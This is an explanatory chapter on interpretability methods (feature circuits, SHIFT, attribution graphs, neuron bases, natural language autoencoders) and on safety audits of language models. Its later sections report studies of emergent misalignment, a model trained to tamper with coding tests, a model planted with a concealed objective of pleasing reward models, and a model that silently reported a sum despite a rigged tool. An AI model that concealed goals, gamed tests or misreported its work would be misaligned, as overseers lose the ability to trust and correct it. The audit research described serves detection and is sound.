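Explaining how a model produces an answer requires knowing how its features work together, as well as which ones affect the answer. To continue "The athlete that the managers like", for example, a model has to keep track of "athlete" as the subject, ignore "managers" and choose a singular verb. These steps may involve different features at different tokens and layers. A circuit is the set of model parts that carry out a behaviour, together with the connections between them. A circuit made of SAE features could explain a behaviour step by step, if the features do what their labels suggest.

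### Circuits for choosing "is" or "are"

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. They used SAEs for the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Their data were pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measured the model's preference between two verb forms:

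m = log P("are") − log P("is")

A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on the first sentence but the feature takes its value from the second. This is patching applied to one feature at a time. If patching a plural-noun feature into "The teacher" raises m by 2, the odds of "are" over "is" rise about sevenfold.

The researchers estimated these effects from gradients, as attribution does, but a single gradient can miss an effect that begins only above a certain strength. Suppose that a feature f is at 0 on the first sentence and at 1 on the second, and that it contributes max(0, f − 0.75) to m. Patching it raises m by 0.25, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues chose, averages the gradient over ten points between the two values:

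estimated effect = average gradient × (second value − first value)

Here three of the ten points (0.8, 0.9 and 1) are above 0.75 and have a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 0.3. In the real models, the single gradient was accurate for most features, but its estimates were too low in the earliest layers.

The model may also use information the SAEs leave out, so Marks and colleagues treated each reconstruction error as a node in the circuit, alongside the features, and estimated its effect in the same way. They kept the nodes with effects above a threshold and used a similar calculation to select the connections between them.

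They then scored each circuit C by setting everything outside it to its average value. If m(C) is the model's average preference in that condition, m(M) the preference of the full model and m(∅) the preference when every node is at its average, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. Completeness is the same score computed on the model without the circuit, and should be 0. This second score is needed because a circuit can leave out redundant features. In the toy model with two copies of the question feature, a circuit with just one copy has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, the worst result, because the other copy can produce the full preference on its own.

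About 100 nodes explained most of the preference in Pythia, and about 500 in Gemma. Explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison somewhat favours the SAEs, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits' performance, so the high faithfulness depends partly on nodes that nobody can interpret. The researchers also scored only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

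The completeness results are better evidence that the model uses the features. Ablating only a few features destroyed the preference, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place.

To get circuits small enough to read, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. They studied sentence beginnings such as "The girl that the teacher sees", which continue with "has". In both models, some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number past it. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track the number of its main noun. The models use mostly the same features for "The secretaries near the cars", which has a different grammatical structure.

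This is a plausible account of how the models skip over the nearer noun. But each of these small circuits has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the part of the mechanism that people have examined accounts for about a fifth of the preference.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could use a circuit's labels to change how a model generalises. They trained classifiers on Pythia's and Gemma's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

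Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person read each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Retrain the classifier on the same biased data, with those features still ablated.

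They found 67 features in Pythia's circuit and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including ones that promote language associated with women. They judged 43 of the 46 features in Gemma's circuit irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, overall and for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
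|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Ablating random features | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used labels that separate gender from profession. Ablating random features is a weak control because most of them hardly affect the classifier. A stricter control used the balanced labels to find the 55 Pythia features that contributed most to detecting gender, then ablated those. This gave the same overall accuracy as SHIFT but lower accuracy for the worst group, 62.9%. So in Pythia, people reading feature labels chose features at least as well as a method that used the balanced labels. In Gemma, that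 method did somewhat better than SHIFT without retraining, with 80.8% accuracy overall and 56.7% for the worst group.

*SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique, showed that the task was easier than it looked by getting the same result without an SAE. The researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained an ordinary probe on the biased data. With activations from Pythia's first layer, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. With activations from layer 4, which the original classifier used, overall accuracy was 86.5%.

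The critique also attributes much of SHIFT's success in Pythia to features for individual words. Ablating only the 10 features from the SAE on the word embeddings gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, without retraining. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The Gemma experiment had no SAE on the embeddings, so embedding features can't explain its good result, but features in early layers can also respond to single words.

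The critique attributes this to the dataset, not the method. In a discussion of SAE research, Marks agreed that the task was easier than expected and was therefore less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But Marks sees the main use of SHIFT as removing a known cue when no labelled data isolate it, and deleting a list of words can't always do that. For example, a model may learn to tell people what they already believe instead of what it represents as true. These two tendencies could produce the same answers throughout training, and neither is tied to particular words that someone could delete.

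### Replacing a model's MLPs with features

SAEs describe activations but not the computation that turns one activation into the next. A transcoder is a related network that approximates this computation for an MLP by taking the MLP's input and predicting its output as a sum of a few features. Each feature therefore reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs at its own layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

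ŷ_ℓ = Σ a_i d_i,ℓ

where the sum covers all features that read at layer ℓ or earlier, a_i is a feature's strength, and d_i,ℓ is the direction that it adds at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Putting these features in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. The tests were fairly hard, since they left out tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. The mismatches arose partly because errors build up from layer to layer.

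For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a closer copy of the model. They add the reconstruction errors back in and freeze the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and its scaling of activations. These corrections guarantee that the copy's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

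Fixing these steps makes the direct effects between features easy to calculate. An active feature s contributes

a_s × w_s→t

to the input of a later feature t, where w_s→t is the strength of the connection. Suppose that a "Texas" feature is at 2 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 1.5, and that a "capital" feature is at 1 and connects to it with a weight of 2. They contribute 3 and 2. If "say Austin" fires only when its input is above 4, it needs both.

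An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, as links running from the input tokens through the active features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune those with little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They then group features with similar roles by hand, because there are still too many to follow individually.

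### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas and capitals directly with Austin.

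The graph contained two routes to the answer, Austin. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate "say Austin" features. In the other, the Dallas features promoted Austin without going through Texas.

The researchers then intervened on the original model. They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

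The researchers tested the Texas step most directly by swapping the Texas features for the corresponding California ones. They found the California features by running a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is stronger evidence than steering a single feature towards its label. If the California features only made the model write about California, "Los Angeles" would have been just as reasonable an answer. The answer "Sacramento" suggests that later layers combined the new state with the request for a capital, as the graph predicted. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

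The swap doesn't show how much the model relies on the Texas step when nobody intervenes. Inhibiting features here meant setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values, which does more than remove them, as with the code-error feature at −5. If the Texas features were only set to zero, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin might be enough to produce the right answer.

Changes in other features are weaker evidence than changes in the answer. The intervention procedure holds the layers up to a chosen point at their altered values, which guarantees that some features change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard effects on the model's output as the most important check.

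### Where attribution graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model computes.

Many failures come from fixing the attention patterns. The graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but not to anything that explains how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

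In other cases, the transcoder fails to capture the computation. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku still refused. But nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, which have no incoming links, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The explanation for why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore includes features missing from the graph. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

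Splitting and absorption make it harder to generalise from one prompt to others, because the model may use different features for the same step each time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none.

Even a clear graph may describe the replacement model better than it describes the original model. Across pairs of features, one feature's influence on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

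A cross-layer transcoder can also shorten a process that takes several steps in the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder limited to single layers had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer version, first-layer features replaced the whole chain. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the information gradually, the graph doesn't show it.

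Several other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. A joint review by researchers from five organisations, with an opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that these versions reproduced many of the findings. It also describes a disagreement about addition. Earlier research had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead contain "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both descriptions could be accurate for the same sum, but the review warns that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate pieces. Each graph covers only one sum, such as 57 + 39, so finding a general method for addition requires comparing many graphs.

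### Do the effects of single features add up?

Researchers who explain an answer by listing each feature's contribution usually assume that the contributions can be added together. The SAE rebuilds an activation by adding its features' directions, but later layers may respond to combinations of features in ways that can't be predicted from any single feature.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by ablating features in many combinations. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and measured the model's output for 384 random subsets, removing the features outside the subset and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They used 256 of the subsets to fit an additive model,

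g(S) ≈ θ_0 + Σ θ_i (for each feature i in S),

where g(S) is the output when the features in S remain. They then measured how much of the variation in the other 128 it failed to explain.

The main experiments covered six tasks in each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Across these 18 settings, the median unexplained share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. For subject-verb agreement, it was 3.7%, 2.4% and 3.1% in the three models, respectively. Adding up effects is therefore a good approximation at these layers.

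However, the main layers were fairly late. At the earliest layers the researchers tested in these models, the unexplained share for three of the tasks was between 11% and 28%. More computation follows an early layer, so features have more opportunity to interact. This is a problem for circuits, which often begin with features in early layers.

The additive model's coefficients are also averages over many combinations of ablations, so they can differ from the effects of ablating one feature at a time. In the toy model with two copies of the question feature, the output is 2 if either copy remains and 0 if neither does. The best additive model gives each copy an effect of 1 and leaves a third of the variance unexplained, but ablating either copy alone has no effect. So even when an additive model fits well, adding up the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of ablating several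 features together.

As a control, Ma, Mei and Sala described the same 16 contributions with a different set of directions, made by randomly rotating the original ones while keeping their total the same. The SAE features were closer to additive than the rotated directions in all 18 settings, although the difference was negligible in some. For agreement in Mistral, the unexplained share was 2.2% with SAE features and 12.0% with rotated directions. This is some evidence that later layers treat SAE features as separate things. But removing a rotated direction can leave the underlying features at negative or exaggerated strengths, which may account for part of the gap.

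Adding terms for pairs of features improved predictions in every setting. The improvement was largest in a steering experiment with 16 published features, each at a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tried 1,024 combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including pairs reduced that to 39%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78. Effects are less likely to add up in this experiment because features at different layers can alter one another's inputs, and because accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another. When steering with several features at once, it is therefore safer to test the combination than to add up the features' separate effects.

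### Neurons as the alternative unit

All these methods first train another network to supply the features. Some researchers now argue that this step is unnecessary because the model's own neurons are already good units for tracing circuits.

The comparison in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, with 100 nodes against 1,500 neurons, seemed to rule this out, but Arora and colleagues argue that it used the wrong neurons. An MLP computes its neurons' activities with a nonlinear function, then mixes them into an output vector. The earlier work treated each number in that output as a neuron. The nonlinear function acts on each real neuron separately, which encourages useful information to line up with individual neurons during training. It has no such effect on the individual numbers in the output.

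In Llama 3.1 8B, using the real neurons made agreement circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, RelP, closed most of the remaining gap. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a factor set by the current input, so it needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and matched the features of SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. The SAE circuits could include error nodes, so the comparison didn't obviously handicap them. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas analysis on the chat version of the model. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

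These results show that neuron circuits can be small, but a small circuit is a useful explanation only if people can understand its parts. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have tried to show that the parts are understandable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In InceptionV1, an older image model, a car feature had seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata helped discover that circuit in 2019 and now says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons.

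InceptionV1 also had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural components but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative extremes separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3 32B, about 90% of these had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which could count as one job or two. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron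 scored 0 out of 14.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6 35B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then sorted each neuron's strong activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

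They also had AI agents run experiments and write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The test is more demanding than those used for most automatic labels of SAE features, because the rest of the model has to be able to use the predicted activations.

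Neurons have the advantage that they need no extra training, have no reconstruction error, and don't change with a random seed or a chosen width. Someone who traces a circuit through neurons is studying the original model throughout.

A defender of SAEs could reply that telling a neuron's strongest passages from random text is fairly easy, and that Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of features can score well even when the model is untrained. The 92.2% figure may also make neuron activity sound sparser than it is. If 100,000 neurons process a token, keeping 7.8% of them still leaves 7,800 active, compared with an average of 235 active features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of those neurons may be irrelevant to a given answer, but the same is true of most active features.

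The best direct evidence on this side comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who compared their transcoders with neurons in the same model, ignoring activations below various thresholds. The transcoders did much better than the neurons on combined measures of accuracy, sparsity and interpretability. Human raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* also favoured SAE features over neurons, but their ratings are less useful here because the "neurons" again included numbers that aren't neurons in the usual sense. No one has yet repeated the transcoder comparison with the neuron descriptions that Goodfire's agents produce, which may be much better than the earlier ones.

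Neurons also exist only inside MLPs. A concept in the residual stream may come from the word embeddings, from attention or from many neurons at once, and in each case an SAE could represent it with a single feature where no single neuron would. The disagreement doesn't extend to how to trace or test a circuit, though. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the rest of their method still yields useful insights when raw neurons replace transcoder features.

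## Safety audits: features for misaligned personas and hidden goals

Safety auditors look for harmful or hidden tendencies in a model, ideally before release. Finding a deception feature is by itself little evidence that a model is deceptive, because even an honest model has to represent deception to summarise a spy novel or explain a phishing email.

Templeton and colleagues found many safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for lying, power-seeking, sycophancy and backdoors in code. They cautioned against reading too much into the existence of these features, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". A feature that fires on lies is evidence of the knowledge, and steering can provide evidence of the capability. Whether the model actually lies depends on what it does without steering.

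### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Auditors sometimes have two versions of a model, only one of which behaves badly, and can look for features that differ between them. Jan Betley and colleagues created such a case in 2025, when they found that training a model further on insecure code could make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using insecure code and bad advice on eight subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In an example from OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a version trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money and began its list with robbing a bank.

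To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They went through four steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, before and after the extra training, and calculated how much each feature's average activity had changed.
2. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
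3. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction with the same ten features, to see whether the misalignment went away.

The feature with the strongest effect fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts for a chatbot to play such a character. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature.

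Each feature's number is its rank by how much its activity rose, so number 1 rose most. The toxic persona is number 10, and the other nine features kept are numbers 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. A researcher who had stopped after this ranking would have put nine features ahead of the toxic persona, which mattered most, and none of those nine was kept.

The table compares three of the ten features with the fine-tuned models. The second column gives the share of misaligned answers, and the third gives the rate of factual errors on a separate set of prompts.

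| Model | Misaligned answers | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Steered with toxic persona (10) | 57% | 0% |
| Steered with sarcastic advice (89) | 43% | 0% |
| Steered with sarcasm and satire (31) | 38% | 22% |
| Trained on bad advice (eight versions) | 56–71% | 61–92% |
| Trained on insecure code | 20% | 12% |

Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature makes it about as malicious as training it on bad advice does, but doesn't make it get facts wrong. The feature could therefore explain why the misbehaviour spreads to new subjects, but not all the effects of that training. Wang and colleagues found that no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

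Steering the misaligned models away from the feature removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, which had the least to begin with. OpenAI reports that it did not do so for the model trained on bad legal advice. This comes closer to testing whether the feature is necessary than making a well-behaved model malicious does. But like setting the code-error feature to −5, it isn't ablation, and the strengths needed were large enough to make some answers incoherent.

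The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one in the main comparison. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues propose using it as an early warning. But the model may only have learned to represent bad advice, without becoming more likely to give it.

Another experiment gives some support to the idea that the toxic persona feature can give early warning of misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. The model scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation, but the feature was more active than in a comparison model, and other evaluations found more deceptive behaviour. One of them measured whether the model confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have. Steering with the toxic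 persona feature did not increase that behaviour, but steering with a separate deception feature did, so a feature can help warn of a behaviour it doesn't cause.

### Better ways to choose candidates

Ranking features by their change in activity is a weak filter, and two later studies measured how weak. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced it with attribution. They took a misaligned model and collected pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one acceptable. For each answer, they estimated how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along a feature's direction returned to its average:

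δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā its average over many prompts, d the feature's decoder direction and g the gradient of the loss on that answer. Suppose the activation's component along d is 3, and its average is 1. If the gradient along d is −0.5 for the misaligned answer and 0.2 for the acceptable one, δ is 1 and −0.4 respectively. The difference of 1.4 estimates how much the component's above-average value raises the log-probability of the misaligned answer relative to the acceptable one.

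This method needs only one model, whereas comparing activity needs two closely related ones. It also uses the whole component of the activation along d, including what other features contribute, so a feature can score highly on a token where it doesn't fire.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the top 100 features from each ranking. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second fault, where a model endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. One feature ranked first by attribution for both faults and also steered most strongly towards each. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it produces incendiary text, so the researchers call it "provocative". An auditor looking only for features about flattery would probably have skipped it.

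In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the original approach on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained one copy of each model on bad advice and another on good advice in the same field, so that features reflecting only the subject matter would cancel out. From the features whose activity differed most between the two copies, they picked 25 to 39 per model whose labels suggested a link to misalignment.

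Steering caused misalignment for only 25 of the 126 chosen features (20%). A feature's rank by change in activity did not correlate with the effect of steering it. In Gemma 3 27B, however, steering a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

Choosing features by their labels worked better than choosing them at random. As a control, the researchers steered each model with 50 random features from the same pool of features with large changes, and these almost never produced coherent misalignment. In the three models with reported averages, the best rate for a random feature averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by label. Labels were more useful here than in some of the steering results in earlier sections, although four out of five sensible-looking candidates still failed.

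The study also tested whether a rise in feature activity is enough to cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features, then fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each. This raised the matching feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases. They checked for misalignment with three of the features. Human-written documents did not reliably produce it, even after cleaning and reformatting. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The rise in activity was often smaller than the one caused by bad advice, so a larger rise might have had a different effect.

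Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherence. Training the same model on pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers. Both the content of the documents and the question-and-answer format therefore contributed to the misalignment.

### Features that cause and features that prevent

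A feature that can remove misalignment may not be the one that causes it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the features at the bottom of the original ranking, whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest is most active on the marker that begins each of the assistant's turns. It was the only feature for which increasing its activity brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model.

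Lowering many of these features in the original GPT-4o did little to make it malicious. Lowering the assistant feature made its answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. Experiments that steer in only one direction can miss this distinction. If researchers had only repaired the misaligned models, they could have mistaken the loss of the assistant feature for the main cause of misalignment.

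Vetter and colleagues found that the features inducing the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from models trained on bad advice. Each of these features is enough to produce misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned models apparently also produce them in some other way.

### The auditing game

In all these studies, the researchers already knew what misbehaviour they were trying to explain. In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers planted a hidden objective in a model to test whether teams could find it without being told what it was.

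*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained to have a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, even at the user's expense. Reward models are the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model first learned from text about an invented research paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as preferences for recipes that include chocolate and against advising people to see a doctor. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

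Wang and colleagues report that some teams in the game used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. But success depended on access to that data, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and semantic search, a much simpler tool that finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was also a good baseline. Marks, one of the researchers behind the game, concluded that fewer tasks than expected need interpretability methods, and that training data is easier than expected to understand without them.

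Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have worked as a complicated way to search the data for incriminating passages, and that SAEs may miss concepts that are rare in their own training text.

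The missing London boroughs left open whether a concept's frequency in the model's training text or in the SAE's matters more for whether the SAE learns a feature for it. The second problem bears on this question because the model's training text included the invented paper, but the second SAE's did not. That SAE's failure suggests that if an SAE's training text doesn't cover a concept, the SAE can miss it even when the concept shapes the model's behaviour.

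### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of a list of features. Part of the motivation, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that the outputs of tools such as SAEs need interpretation. Someone has to work out what each feature means before using it.

An NLA consists of two language models, which start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Each training step works as follows:

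1. The verbaliser writes descriptions z of an activation h.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate ĥ.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions with a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h.

An NLA uses up to about 500 tokens of text in place of an SAE's short list of active features. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

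This reward doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true. In some early runs without initial training, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages and guessed what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Rewording the finished descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction, so the two parts don't seem to rely on a hidden code. However, the researchers acknowledge that training on Claude's guesses introduces unknown biases.

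The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred over several tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

These errors are one reason the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. When an NLA describes what a model suspects or intends, there is no text to check the description against, as there is for a statement about the input. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it is more able than a linear probe or an SAE encoder to infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Even an accurate description, like a feature label, doesn't show whether the model uses what is described.

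### NLAs and SAEs on the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different sets of tools to investigate the model from the auditing game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that did not include the invented paper. An audit succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd preferences were documented faults of reward models.

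With the NLA, agents could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the answer to known biases in reward models. The NLA also improved results when agents could search all the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any setting. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting the separate preferences.

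The comparison partly reflects how the two tools started. The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper, while the SAE had to learn everything from generic text. An auditor can also start an NLA from a copy of a real model, so this is a practical advantage for NLAs, but it doesn't show that sentences are inherently better than features at describing activations.

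Search was again a strong alternative to the NLA. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, they often typed "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the connection.

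The test also scores agents on discovering information the model has learned. That is reasonable here because the model's creators trained it to act on that information. With an ordinary model, an auditor would need further evidence that the information affected its answers. The results also come from only one model. Anthropic's AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, allows broader comparisons between tools.

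### Checks in the audits of Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In these conversations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model used it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They later found such examples, which is good evidence for the explanation that doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions.

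In another case, SAE features provided the check. The model had to solve a sum whose answer is 491, using a tool the auditors had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to mislead anyone.

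An attribution graph showed "ends in 91" features active while the model was still reading the problem. These features had a larger estimated contribution to the answer than an "ends in 92" feature active on the tool's output. Inhibiting the "91" features would test this estimate directly.

Researchers can also intervene through the NLA itself. They edit a description, pass the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steer with the difference:

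Δ = reconstruction of the edited description − reconstruction of the original

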